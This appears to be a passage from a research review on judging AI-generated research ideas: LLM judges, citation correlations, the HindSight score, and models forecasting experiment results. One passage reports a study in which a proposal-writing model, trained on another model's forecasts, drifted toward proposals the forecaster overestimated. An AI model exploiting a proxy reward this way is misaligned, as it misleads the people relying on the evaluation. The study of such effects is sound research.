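Carrying out a research idea takes a lot of work, but some ideas can be tested more easily because other researchers have since published something similar. If a system proposes ideas using only the literature up to a certain date, those ideas can be checked against papers published later. *HindSight*, a March 2026 paper by Bo Jiang of Temple University, checked 200 ideas this way and compared the results with a language-model judge's ratings.

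### How HindSight scores an idea

Jiang set the date at June 2023 and picked ten topics in AI, such as diffusion models and retrieval-augmented generation. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, wrote ten ideas per topic in each of two ways. In the first, it read a published paper, identified an open problem and proposed a method, using a search limited to papers from before June 2023. In the second, it received only the topic's name and a general instruction to propose an idea.

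Jiang then collected 27,589 papers on the ten topics from June 2023 to December 2025. SPECTER2, a model made for scientific text, produced an embedding for every idea and for every paper's title and abstract. For each idea, a program found the 20 papers with the highest cosine similarity and kept those at 0.96 or above as matches. Each paper *p* has an impact score:

$$h(p) = 0.6\,\hat{c}(p) + 0.4\,v(p)$$

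Here $\hat{c}(p)$ is the paper's citation count, rescaled so that the least-cited paper in the collection has 0 and the most-cited has 1. The term $v(p)$ is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 if it did not. An idea's score is the highest impact score among its matches $M(i)$, or zero if it has none:

$$\text{HindSight}(i) = \max_{p \in M(i)} h(p)$$

Suppose an idea matches two papers. One appeared at a leading conference and has a rescaled citation count of 0.05, and the other appeared elsewhere and has a count of 0.20. Their impact scores are 0.43 and 0.12, so the idea gets the higher score, 0.43.

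The judge was Qwen3-32B, which comes from a different developer than Llama. It rated each idea from 1 to 10 for novelty, feasibility, expected impact and overall quality, and Jiang averaged three ratings of each.

### How the ratings compared with the scores

The judge gave the two groups almost the same average score for overall quality, 7.44 for the ideas based on literature and 7.40 for the others. Their average HindSight scores were far apart, at 0.297 and 0.119. Most of this gap arose because 81 per cent of the ideas based on literature matched a later paper, compared with 42 per cent of the others. Among the ideas with a match, the averages were about 0.37 and 0.28.

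Jiang also correlated ratings with scores within each group:

| Quality rated | ρ, with literature | *p* | ρ, without literature | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.29 | 0.003 | −0.14 | 0.16 |
| Expected impact | −0.22 | 0.025 | −0.15 | 0.14 |
| Feasibility | 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Overall | −0.08 | 0.46 | −0.12 | 0.22 |

The overall rating did not help identify ideas with high HindSight scores. For the literature-based ideas, the correlation was −0.08, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.27 to 0.12. When Jiang divided the ideas into high and low on each measure, the judge and HindSight agreed on 51 of the 100 literature-based ideas, about as many as expected by chance.

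Jiang's explanation is that the judge rates grand but vague ideas highly. For example, it gave 8.0 to a game-theoretic framework for AI alignment that matched no paper, but 7.33, a below-median rating, to a specific proposal for speeding up image generation that matched a paper with 53 citations. Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that sound novel but never turn into real research.

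### Why novelty and HindSight scores pull apart

HindSight's method partly explains a negative correlation with novelty, because it gives higher scores to ideas that resemble published work. An idea that nobody else had within 30 months scores zero, however good it is, so even a perfect judge of novelty might give its highest ratings to ideas with low scores. Jiang acknowledges this "conformity bias" and accepts it in order to measure whether ideas anticipate real research trends. That is a reasonable defence of the score, but it doesn't support the claim that the judge overvalues novelty, because the score doesn't measure novelty.

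Taking the highest score among the matches also favours ideas in crowded areas. About 8 per cent of the papers in the collection appeared at a leading conference. If matches were random draws from the collection, the chance of including such a paper would be 8 per cent for an idea with one match, 53 per cent for an idea with nine and 81 per cent for an idea with 20. For most ideas, the conference term affects the score far more than citations do. The median score of the ideas based on literature was 0.403, which corresponds to a conference paper with about half a per cent as many citations as the most-cited paper. If a judge correctly rated ideas in crowded areas as less novel, its ratings would correlate negatively with these scores.

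Broad ideas may also match more papers. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, had models propose ideas from a field's recent papers and looked for matches in roughly the next four months. A language model that hadn't seen the later papers rated how broad 832 of the ideas were. Of the narrowest ideas, 20.5 per cent matched a later paper, compared with 40.6 per cent of the broadest. This fits poorly with Jiang's view that vague ideas match nothing, although Li and colleagues had a language model confirm each match, while Jiang used a similarity threshold. People also have trouble judging whether ideas and papers match; in an earlier experiment, eight annotators had a kappa of only 0.135.

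Another problem is that Llama's training data run to December 2023, six months past the cutoff, so they may include some of the papers whose ideas Llama was supposed to predict. Jiang calls these six months a safety margin against leakage, but they would be one only if the training data ended before the cutoff.

The judge's training data could distort the correlations more directly. Qwen3 dates from 2025, and Jiang doesn't report when its training data end. If those data included papers from 2023 and 2024, Qwen3 would have rated ideas resembling them as less novel, while HindSight scores those same ideas highly. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) guards against this by using only models whose training ended before the paper's cutoff of March 2026.

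The statistics are also fairly weak. With eight correlations, at least one may look significant by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.006. Only the correlation for novelty among the literature-based ideas meets that threshold. Its interval runs from about −0.46 to −0.10, and the true uncertainty is probably greater, because ideas on the same topic compete for the same matches. The other group's weaker correlation (−0.14, compared with −0.29) doesn't contradict this result, since the difference could easily be chance. Jiang suggests those ideas varied less in quality. Also, 58 of them tied at zero, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

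Finally, the results depend on the similarity threshold for a match, which was chosen from a narrow range because nearly all similarities fell between 0.91 and 0.98. At a threshold of 0.93, almost every idea had a match, and the average score of the group with access to literature was only 1.1 times that of the other group. At 0.965, it was 3.8 times that of the other group. The group with access to literature scored higher at every threshold, but Jiang reports how the threshold affects only the difference between groups, not the correlations.

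Jiang lists the use of one judge, one embedding model and an incomplete collection of papers as limitations. Jiang also notes that an idea may score zero only because nobody has pursued it yet. Jiang still thinks judges can be useful for quick screening, with HindSight as a later check, but the near-zero correlation for the overall rating gives little support for this, at least with this judge.

### Human review scores and citations

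Finished papers have their own citations, so there is no need to match an idea to someone else's work. Human reviewers of these papers can also see the results, but their scores have often predicted citations poorly, as at the 2014 NeurIPS conference.

Cortes and Lawrence had sent about a tenth of that year's submissions to two independent committees. This makes it possible to compare how reproducible each kind of score was with how well it predicted citations:

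| Reviewers' answer | Correlation between the two committees | Correlation with citations, accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Confidence in the review | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Likely impact | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The most reproducible score was the worst predictor of citations. The figures in the two columns aren't strictly comparable, because only the first includes rejected papers.

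The review form had a separate question about impact, which reviewers were to answer independently of the quality score. It gave the example of a technically strong paper that would lead to little further research. The low correlation between quality scores and citations is therefore not a failed forecast, because reviewers weren't trying to predict citations when they scored quality. Their answers about impact were closer to a forecast, but the correlation with citations was only slightly higher.

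Larger samples give similar results. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) examined 15,002 accepted papers with at least one citation. The correlation between the average review score and the logarithm of citations per month was 0.19 overall, 0.12 to 0.19 for individual years of ICLR, and 0.09 to 0.10 for NeurIPS from 2021 to 2023.

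### Model review scores and citations

*Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, December 2025) tested nine open-weight models as reviewers of full papers, mostly from machine-learning conferences. Human reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.14 with citations over five years, compared with 0.21 for the best model, gpt-oss-120b. No model's scores had a correlation above 0.16 with the human scores.

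One reason to doubt the model's lead over the reviewers is that it may be due to chance. In a later test on the same dataset, Akella and colleagues compared two versions of gpt-oss-120b's scores on 339 papers. If the correlations with citations are based on about as many papers, their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, running from 0.11 to 0.31 for the model and from 0.03 to 0.24 for the humans.

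The choice of papers may also have put the human reviewers at a disadvantage. Akella and colleagues list three groups in the dataset they used to test whether models could spot highly cited papers: highly cited papers that reviewers had recognised, highly cited papers that reviewers had missed, and less-cited papers that reviewers had rated highly. The list omits less-cited papers with low ratings, which reviewers were right about. Leaving them out lowers the correlation between human scores and citations, through the same mechanism as Berkson's effect. It would lower the model's correlation much less, because the model's scores were only weakly related to the reviewers'. The researchers use the same dataset for the correlations, so the comparison is probably unfair to the humans.

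The model's training data may also have included some information about what happened to the papers. Only papers from about 2020 or earlier had five full years of citations by late 2025, and gpt-oss-120b dates from 2025. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) reports that how well models remember a paper correlates at about 0.15 with its citation count, which is not far below 0.21. However, the correlation was stronger for papers from 2024 than for those from 2023. The 2024 papers had almost no citations when the models were trained, so memory of citation counts is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

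The second study, from October 2026, avoids this problem. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, tested GPT-4o mini on papers submitted to ICLR 2025, after the model's release. The model read only titles and abstracts, and Huang and Zhou used it in five ways:

- direct rating, in which it scores one paper at a time;
- anchor rating, in which it also sees three similar papers with their human scores;
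- group rating, in which it scores five papers together;
- Elo, in which it picks the better of two papers and a chess-style formula turns its choices into ratings;
- a Swiss tournament, in which it compares papers with similar records over several rounds.

Of the 126 papers, the conference accepted 74 and rejected 34, and the authors withdrew 18. The table gives Spearman correlations with the citations these papers received over about 17 months.

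| Scores | All 126 papers | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Group rating | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Elo | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Direct rating | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Swiss tournament | 0.17 | −0.02 | 0.40 |
| Anchor rating | 0.05 | −0.08 | −0.03 |

Human scores did best overall, and the three best model methods ranged from 0.24 to 0.38. Among accepted papers, only group rating correlated significantly with citations. The figures for rejected papers are very imprecise, with an interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.66 around a correlation of 0.41.

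A model's scores could correlate with citations merely because they reproduce what reviewers already think. To check this, Huang and Zhou calculated partial correlations, which estimate the relation that remains among papers with the same human score. If *m* stands for the model's scores, *c* for citations and *h* for human scores, the formula is

$$r_{mc \cdot h} = \frac{r_{mc} - r_{mh}\, r_{hc}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{mh}^2)(1 - r_{hc}^2)}}$$

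Group rating had a correlation of 0.380 with citations and 0.242 with human scores, and human scores had a correlation of 0.568 with citations. Controlling for human scores, the partial correlation between group rating and citations was (0.380 − 0.242 × 0.568) / 0.799 = 0.30. Elo scores correlated more strongly with human scores, at 0.353, so more of their correlation with citations overlapped with that of the human scores, and their partial correlation was only 0.14. The partial correlation for direct rating was 0.09.

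Group rating may therefore have picked up something relevant to citations that the reviewers missed. Huang and Zhou present this as an idea to test further, because the sample is small and comes from a single conference. The group ratings are also averages of three runs, while the other methods' ratings come from one. Averaging five runs of direct rating raised its correlation with human scores from 0.40 to 0.48, so part of group rating's advantage may come from averaging.

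### How human scores can correlate at 0.05, 0.14 and 0.57

The samples differ in how widely the scores vary. Huang and Zhou chose papers from across the scale, so the human scores in their sample had a standard deviation of 2.16, compared with 1.16 among all 11,513 scored submissions. If scores for the 126 papers had a standard deviation of 2.16, Thorndike's formula reduces a correlation of 0.57 to about 0.35 at a standard deviation of 1.16. The NeurIPS figure of 0.05 comes from accepted papers alone, whose scores vary even less.

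Incomplete citation data can make an even larger difference. In an earlier version of their analysis, Huang and Zhou used another citation source, which listed 57 per cent of the papers as uncited. Human scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with citations, and Elo had 0.20, so the model seemed to be as good as the reviewers. The researchers then collected the citation data again up to the same date, keeping the human and model scores unchanged. Only 8 per cent of the papers were now uncited, and the human correlation rose to 0.56.

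Pooling conferences probably lowers the figure in the December 2025 study, because a score of 6 can mean different things at different conferences. Hoepner and colleagues trained a small model to predict which of two papers had the higher review score. It was correct about 58 to 59 per cent of the time within NeurIPS or ICLR, but did no better than guessing when they combined all the conferences.

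Human scores also have an advantage over the model's because they can influence citations, whereas nobody acted on the model's scores. High human scores lead to acceptance, which brings a paper more readers and probably more citations. This cannot fully explain the ICLR 2025 result, since human scores still had correlations of 0.43 among accepted papers and 0.41 among rejected papers.

### The best judge depends on the outcome

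Huang and Zhou ranked their five methods by how well each tracked reviewer scores, citations and acceptance decisions. The three rankings were all different, and no method came first in all of them. On the 126 papers, Elo agreed with reviewers more than direct rating did, and group rating agreed less than either. Of these three methods, group rating tracked citations best.

An AI judge's scores can predict one outcome but not another. Scores from gpt-oss-120b had a correlation of 0.21 with citations but −0.21 with disruption, a measure that is high when later papers cite a work without citing the earlier research it built on. Human scores had a correlation of −0.09 with disruption. The model's scores might help a funder looking for useful additions to established fields, but a funder looking for work that changes a field's direction should probably avoid them.

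Newer models agree more closely with reviewers, but that doesn't settle how well they predict citations. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) compared GPT-5.4's scores for 984 submissions to a language-technology conference with human reviewers' scores, but not with citations. With the best of five prompts, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.28 with those of the closest human reviewer, compared with 0.31 between human reviewers. The model's average correlation over the five prompts was 0.18.

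Citations are only a proxy for the value of research. Cortes and Lawrence point out that citations miss uses in industry and public policy, and Hoepner and colleagues add that an author's network affects citation counts. Citations in patents capture some of the industrial use. *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (2026) compares model scores for biotechnology papers with their patent citations. Average patent citations generally rose with the score, but a notable share of papers with few patent citations also scored well. The scores may therefore help with screening but are unreliable for individual papers.

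The popularity of a topic also affects citations. Hoepner and colleagues trained their small model to predict which of two ICLR papers had more citations per month. It was right 64 per cent of the time from the research hypothesis alone and 65 per cent from the title and abstract. They found that the model using hypotheses relied mainly on the names of methods and topics. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) reduces the effect of topic popularity by comparing papers from the same field and period.

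A judge could predict citations well by learning which topics were fashionable, even if it couldn't tell whether an idea would work. Knowing which topics were fashionable would help little in predicting fitness in Genesys, because every proposal there is for a language-model architecture.

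## Asking the model to forecast the experiment

In several studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers describe a planned experiment to a language model, ask it to forecast the score on a named benchmark, and compare the forecast with the result. Genesys did not ask its reviewers for such forecasts. The best of these forecasts track results far more closely than the general ratings in Genesys or HindSight did. But some models do little better than guessing, and a model that forecasts one task accurately can be almost useless on another.

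### How a forecast differs from a rating

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical forecasting prompt. The prompt contains the description of a machine-learning competition, the complete code of a working solution, that solution's score, a proposed change and the exact code edits. It also includes a ten-minute limit on the new version's running time and a reminder that changes can worsen the score or have no effect. The model must reply with the score it predicts for the new version.

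In one of their examples, the starting solution had a log loss of 0.432 (log loss measures the error in predicted probabilities, so lower is better). Averaging its predictions with those of a second model reduced the log loss to 0.361. A forecast of 0.38 would have been off by 0.019, but a rating of 4 out of 5 for the same idea couldn't be checked this way because it doesn't predict a specific log loss.

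A reviewer with a general rubric also has to decide how much originality or clear writing should count, whereas in a forecast they count only if they affect the measured score. The forecasting prompt specifies the starting program too, which matters because a change that improves one program may do nothing for another that already includes it.

Some researchers, such as Bansal and colleagues, ask the model to predict a number, while others ask it which of two candidates will score higher. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) chose comparisons in *AI Research Preference Models* because, in their early experiments, language models were unreliable at predicting absolute scores.

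### Picking the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a benchmark of such comparisons from conference papers. Each pair consists of two methods that the same paper tested on at least three benchmarks, and the method that won on more of them counts as better. People checked all 1,585 test pairs. At least one method in each pair dates from after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data end, so GPT-4.1 could not simply have remembered the result.

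GPT-4.1 chose correctly in about 52 per cent of pairs, even when given summaries of related papers from a search system. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 did about the same or slightly better. GPT-4.1 reached 77 per cent after training on 6,000 other pairs with known winners.

Wen and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models do no better than guessing, but their scoring may make these models look worse than they are. They showed each pair in both orders and counted the answer as wrong if it changed. A guessing model that gives the same answer in both orders for a share *c* of the pairs has an expected score of *c*/2. GPT-4.1's score of 52 per cent is therefore close to chance only if it almost never changed its answer. If it was consistent on 80 per cent of pairs, for example, it was right on 65 per cent of those.

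Training could also teach a model shortcuts. Papers usually report that their own new method won, so a model might learn to pick whichever idea looks newer. Wen and colleagues found that the trained system's accuracy did not depend on which idea was newer. They also had a language model suggest other shortcuts and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81 per cent of the time when the shortcut pointed to the winner and 69 per cent when it did not. Shortcuts may therefore explain some of its success, but probably not most of it.

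The researchers chose 45 difficult pairs and had five experts judge each one. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9 per cent) and the trained system on 29 (64.4 per cent). Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic raises the human score to 60 per cent, but this means choosing the experts after seeing the answers. With 45 pairs, the 95 per cent interval around the system's score runs from about 50 to 77 per cent, so the size of its lead is very uncertain.

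In the hardest test, Wen and colleagues took 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had already carried out, apparently in the execution study by Si and colleagues, and paired each idea with its baseline. The trained system picked the winner in 21 of the 33 pairs that were not ties. That is 63.6 per cent, with an interval from about 47 to 78 per cent, so the result could be luck. Wen and colleagues don't report how often the new idea beat the baseline. If the new ideas won or lost 21 of the 33 comparisons, a system that always picked the new idea, or always picked the baseline, could have scored just as well.

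*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used public leaderboards instead, to compare ideas from different papers on a single benchmark. Of its 11,488 pairs of ideas, 869 were kept for testing. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, scored 77.1 per cent after training on the rest. GPT-5 scored 61.1 per cent without that training.

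The trained model was right on 71 per cent of pairs whose scores differed by about one standard deviation, and on about 85 per cent of pairs with larger differences. GPT-5 did no better when the difference was larger.

The trained model's advantage disappeared outside language processing. On 705 pairs from fields such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, it scored 45.7 per cent and GPT-5 scored 46.0 per cent. Mule and colleagues also count a pair as correct only if the model gives the right answer in both orders. They put chance at 25 per cent, which is correct for a model that guesses separately each time. However, their trained models gave the same answer in both orders on more than 85 per cent of the main test pairs, and a model that guessed with that consistency would score over 42 per cent. If the trained model was equally consistent in the other fields, 45.7 per cent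 is not much better than guessing.

The main test is also easier than forecasting new research. Its ideas come from the same years as the training ideas, and Qwen3's original training data may include many of the published results. A version of the model trained to reason before answering scored 67.5 per cent on the test pairs from Wen and colleagues. That is encouraging because those pairs came from a different source, but Qwen3 is recent enough that its original training data could include some of those papers too.

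### Comparing complete programs

A model can also compare finished code instead of descriptions of ideas. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formed 18,438 pairs from 895 programs that AI agents had written for 26 machine-learning tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the higher-scoring program in 61.5 per cent of pairs and GPT-5.1 in 58.8 per cent. Always choosing the more complex program was right in 50.8 per cent. Each program appears in an average of 41 pairs, so the evidence is weaker than 18,438 independent comparisons would be.

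The model's forecasts were more accurate when it had information about the data. On a smaller set of 2,292 pairs, accuracy was 56.7 per cent when the model saw only the task and the code. It rose to 61.3 per cent when the model also had a written report on the dataset, which might include the fact that only 8.5 per cent of the cases belonged to one category. With irrelevant information instead, accuracy was 56.8 per cent, so the improvement did not come just from a longer prompt.

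Even running the programs did not always identify the better one. When Zheng and colleagues compared the programs' scores on a held-back part of the training data, the higher-scoring program was the eventual winner in 72.2 per cent of pairs. DeepSeek's 61.5 per cent is about halfway between that figure and guessing.

The researchers also had the model rank up to five programs at once. Spearman's ρ stayed between 0.22 and 0.25, so the model ranked longer lists about as well as it compared pairs. For two programs, ρ is 1 if the order is right and −1 if it is wrong, so the model's accuracy of 61.3 per cent on pairs implies an average ρ of about 0.23. The researchers, however, interpret the result as a failure to rank longer lists. The model picked the best of five programs 31.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

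Pairwise accuracy and correlation are easier to compare after converting one to the other. If predictions and results follow a joint bell curve, an accuracy of *A* corresponds to

$$r = \sin\left(\pi\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

An accuracy of 61.5 per cent then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. The correlation of 0.04 in Genesys corresponds to choosing the better of two designs 51.3 per cent of the time. The conversion somewhat overstates the correlation for Zheng and colleagues' models, because the researchers removed ambiguous pairs.

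### Predicting the size of a change

Bansal and colleagues used eight past competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. For each competition, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 separately proposed changes to a middling solution, wrote and ran the code, and then proposed further changes to the resulting solutions. This produced 288 ideas. Five models then forecast the new score for every idea, and 269 ideas had usable results and forecasts.

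Because the competitions use different measures, the researchers divided each change in score by σ, the standard deviation of the actual changes in that competition. They then fitted a straight line to the forecasts as a function of the results. The *r* and the last column below are calculated from their figures.

| Forecasting model | R² | *r* | Right direction | Average increase in forecast per 1σ of result | Average increase in result per 1σ of forecast |
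|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 82% | 0.61σ | 0.80σ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 78% | 0.57σ | 0.72σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.62 | 76% | 0.56σ | 0.68σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 72% | 0.25σ | 0.72σ |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 69% | 0.21σ | 0.62σ |

Some forecasts were very close to the measured results. In a competition to predict which requests for a free pizza succeeded, Fable 5.1 proposed recording whether the giver's username was known, which is a strong sign that somebody sent a pizza. This improved the score by 2.75σ. Opus 5.5 had forecast an improvement of 2.96σ, while Kimi K3 had forecast a loss of 0.54σ. In a competition to identify dog breeds, however, Opus 5.5 forecast that a stronger penalty on large model weights would lower the score by 1.29σ, but the change raised it by 1.00σ.

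Accuracy also varied widely between competitions. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. Each competition has only about 34 ideas, so a few very large changes can strongly affect its R².

#### Are the forecasts too cautious?

Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes. For ideas that improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 forecast an average improvement of about 1.2σ, and Kimi K3 forecast less than 0.5σ.

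This is correct for ideas picked out by their results, but someone deciding what to run has only the forecasts. The relevant slope is then the one for results as a function of forecasts:

$$\text{slope of results on forecasts} = \frac{R^2}{\text{slope of forecasts on results}}$$

For Opus 5.5, the slope of the result on the forecast is 0.49/0.61 = 0.80. An extra 1σ in its forecast went with only 0.8σ in the result, so its forecasts were slightly too bold. They can be too bold and still underestimate the largest changes, because extreme results are partly due to things the forecaster couldn't foresee. Even an ideal forecaster with limited information would underestimate those changes.

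#### Ideas designed to fail

Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to worsen the score while still looking plausible, because they wanted a balance of good and bad outcomes. An agent choosing among its own best ideas would probably face a narrower range of outcomes. If the forecasts for such a shortlist varied half as much and results scattered around them as widely as before, *r* for Opus 5.5 would fall from 0.70 to 0.44 by Thorndike's formula, and R² from 0.49 to 0.19.

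The deliberately bad ideas also make it easier to predict whether a change will raise or lower the score. When asked to improve the score, Fable 5.1 succeeded with 88 per cent of its ideas, GPT-6 Astra with 62 per cent and Kimi K3 with 52 per cent. When asked to worsen it, they still improved it with 15, 15 and 27 per cent of their ideas respectively. Someone who knew only whether the proposer was trying to improve or worsen the score could therefore have predicted the direction of up to about 74 per cent of the changes, more than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 did. The forecasting prompt did not include the proposer's aim, but a model may be able to recognise an idea designed to fail.

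#### How much noise is in the results?

The researchers ran each idea only once, so they don't know how well a perfect forecaster could have done. In a separate check, Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 implemented the same 66 ideas from three competitions, and their results were within 0.25σ of each other for 58 of them, which suggests that the noise was usually small. The forecasting models may also have read about what worked in the competitions, which are old and public.

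In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) address both problems by using new, unreleased tasks and by repeating runs to estimate the noise. They asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from research runs on four tasks. The models could see the earlier experiments in the same run and their scores. To compare tasks, they divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run, and capped the result at 2. For example, if scores had changed by 0.02 on average, a forecast that was wrong by 0.01 had a scaled error of 0.5.

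Always predicting the run's latest score gave an average error of 0.608, and predicting its best score so far gave 0.561. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 of the experiments nine more times each and estimated that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211. The models have closed about half of the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, which implies an error of about 0.41. The remaining gap is probably a little smaller than these figures suggest, because the 0.211 estimate leaves out differences in how a programmer might implement the same idea.

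These simple comparisons are useful because a numerical forecast can look good just by being close to a typical score. *MLE-World* (2026), which presents a model trained to predict what happens when machine-learning programs run, reports that statistics about a task already predict many validation scores. Bansal and colleagues largely avoid this problem by scoring the predicted change from a known starting point.

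### Supplying the results of earlier experiments

Past results helped more than anything else researchers have tested. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 records of experiments in nine settings for *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, a study led from Amazon. The experiments include changes to how language models train, how they learn mathematics or programming, and how fast they run. They used about 172,000 hours of processor time on H100s, which are high-end AI chips. Each record contains the setting, the change and the resulting gain or loss compared with a fixed reference version.

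The researchers asked Claude Opus 5 to forecast the gain from new changes, with and without earlier records from the same setting in its prompt. They compared it with two simple statistical methods that used the same records. The nearest-neighbour method finds the recorded changes most similar to the new one and takes the median of their gains. Ridge regression turns each change into a list of features $x_i$ and finds the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

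$$\sum_i (g_i - b - x_i \cdot w)^2 + \lambda |w|^2$$

where $g_i$ is the measured gain and $\lambda$ penalises large weights, so that the method doesn't fit chance patterns too closely. The table gives Spearman's ρ between forecasts and results.

| Experiments | Records supplied | Changes forecast | Opus 5 without records | Nearest neighbours | Ridge | Opus 5 with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
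| Training a small standard language model | 320 | 160 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Training a diffusion language model | 536 | 125 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Teaching a model mathematics | 180 | 100 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Training a model to program | 34 | 115 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Making a model run faster | 457 | 98 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Giving the language model records raised its average ρ from 0.51 to 0.77. The nearest-neighbour method beat the language model without records in four of the five settings, so much of the benefit comes from knowing how similar changes turned out. But the language model with records beat both statistical methods in every setting, which suggests that it did more than look up the closest match.

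Wang and colleagues tested 13 language models on the small standard language model. Without records, their ρ ranged from −0.36 to 0.62. With records, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.90, so the worst model with records did better than the best without them. Reasoning effort mattered much less. Without records, raising it from the lowest setting to the highest improved Opus 5's ρ from 0.61 to 0.65, whereas adding records at the lowest setting brought it to 0.89.

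More reasoning did help in the Kaggle experiments, where it raised the R² of Opus 5.5 from 0.35 to 0.49 (*r* from 0.59 to 0.70). Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra improved by similar amounts, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 hardly changed.

#### Records from a different setting

A laboratory starting a new project has no records of its own. To imitate this, Wang and colleagues gave 244 records from four language-model training setups to Opus 5 and asked it to forecast the gains from 71 changes in a fifth setup. They removed records of the same changes and close variants. Across five such tests, ρ averaged 0.63 without records and 0.73 with them. It rose in all five, although in two the 95 per cent interval for the improvement included zero. In one of those two, the forecasts ranked the changes better but were slightly further from the measured gains.

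The statistical methods did badly here, with an average ρ of 0.36 for nearest neighbours and 0.25 for ridge regression. One example involves Muon, an optimizer (the rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training). Similar changes had mostly improved the other setups, so the nearest-neighbour method predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But the fifth setup already used Muon, and the change made it worse by 0.036. Opus 5, without any records, predicted that the change would make it worse by 0.035. Opus 5 could use the description of the setup, which the nearest-neighbour method had no good way to take into account.

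#### When records become out of date

Records of past results also become less useful when the proposals change. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to write proposals and rewarded it according to another model's forecasts. The forecasting model had 100 past results in its prompt. Early in the proposal-writing model's training, the forecaster picked the better of two new proposals 72 per cent of the time. By the end, its accuracy had dropped to 37 per cent, worse than guessing, because the training had favoured proposals that it overestimated. When the researchers periodically ran the highest-rated proposals and added the results to the prompt, accuracy at the end was 61 per cent.

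Researchers can also train the forecaster on past results. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) compares a small model trained on past training runs with methods that only extend a run's own performance curve. On one group of new runs, the trained model's average error was 0.123, compared with 0.252 for the best curve-based method. On another group, the trained model did worse, with an average error of 0.247 compared with 0.185 for the best curve-based method.

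### Why these forecasts did better than general ratings

Newer models are part of the explanation. The reviewers in Genesys date from 2024, and Jaffe and Sherburn found that forecasting errors have fallen fairly steadily in models released since GPT-4 Turbo. Current models also differ widely. In the Kaggle study, five models had the same information about the same ideas, and their R² ranged from 0.13 to 0.49.

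The effect of asking the specific question is harder to determine. In the execution study by Si and colleagues, human reviewers scored each proposal's expected effectiveness, which is fairly close to a forecast, but those scores correlated only weakly with the scores given after the proposals were carried out. Language models might perform differently, but this result is a reason to doubt that asking about effectiveness is enough by itself.

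Seeing the code probably helps strong models. In the Kaggle study, removing the code edits from the prompt lowered R² for the three best models, though the differences were within the margin of error. Opus 5.5 did clearly better with all the extra information, including the code edits and a description of the data, than with the idea alone. The Genesys reviewers saw only pseudocode.

Past results had the largest measured effect on forecast accuracy, but they can't explain all of it. Opus 5 had an average ρ of 0.51 without any past results, and the Kaggle forecasts used none except the current solution's score.

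The candidates also differed more from one another in some of these studies than in Genesys. Bansal and colleagues deliberately included bad ideas, and Mule and colleagues left out pairs with nearly equal scores. The Genesys correlation covers only accepted designs with noisy scores, so even a good forecaster would have had trouble with them.

None of these studies varies the model, the question, the code, the past results and the spread of candidates together. None asks the same model for both a general rating and a forecast of the same candidates. It is therefore unclear whether the Genesys reviewers would have predicted fitness better if their prompt had asked them to.

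## From correlation to choosing the best candidate

A laboratory with 15 proposals and money for one experiment needs to pick a proposal that turns out well, which doesn't require an accurate forecast for all 15. Under simple assumptions, the correlation between ratings and outcomes directly gives the expected gain from that choice, though these assumptions often don't hold for real judges.

### What a correlation is worth

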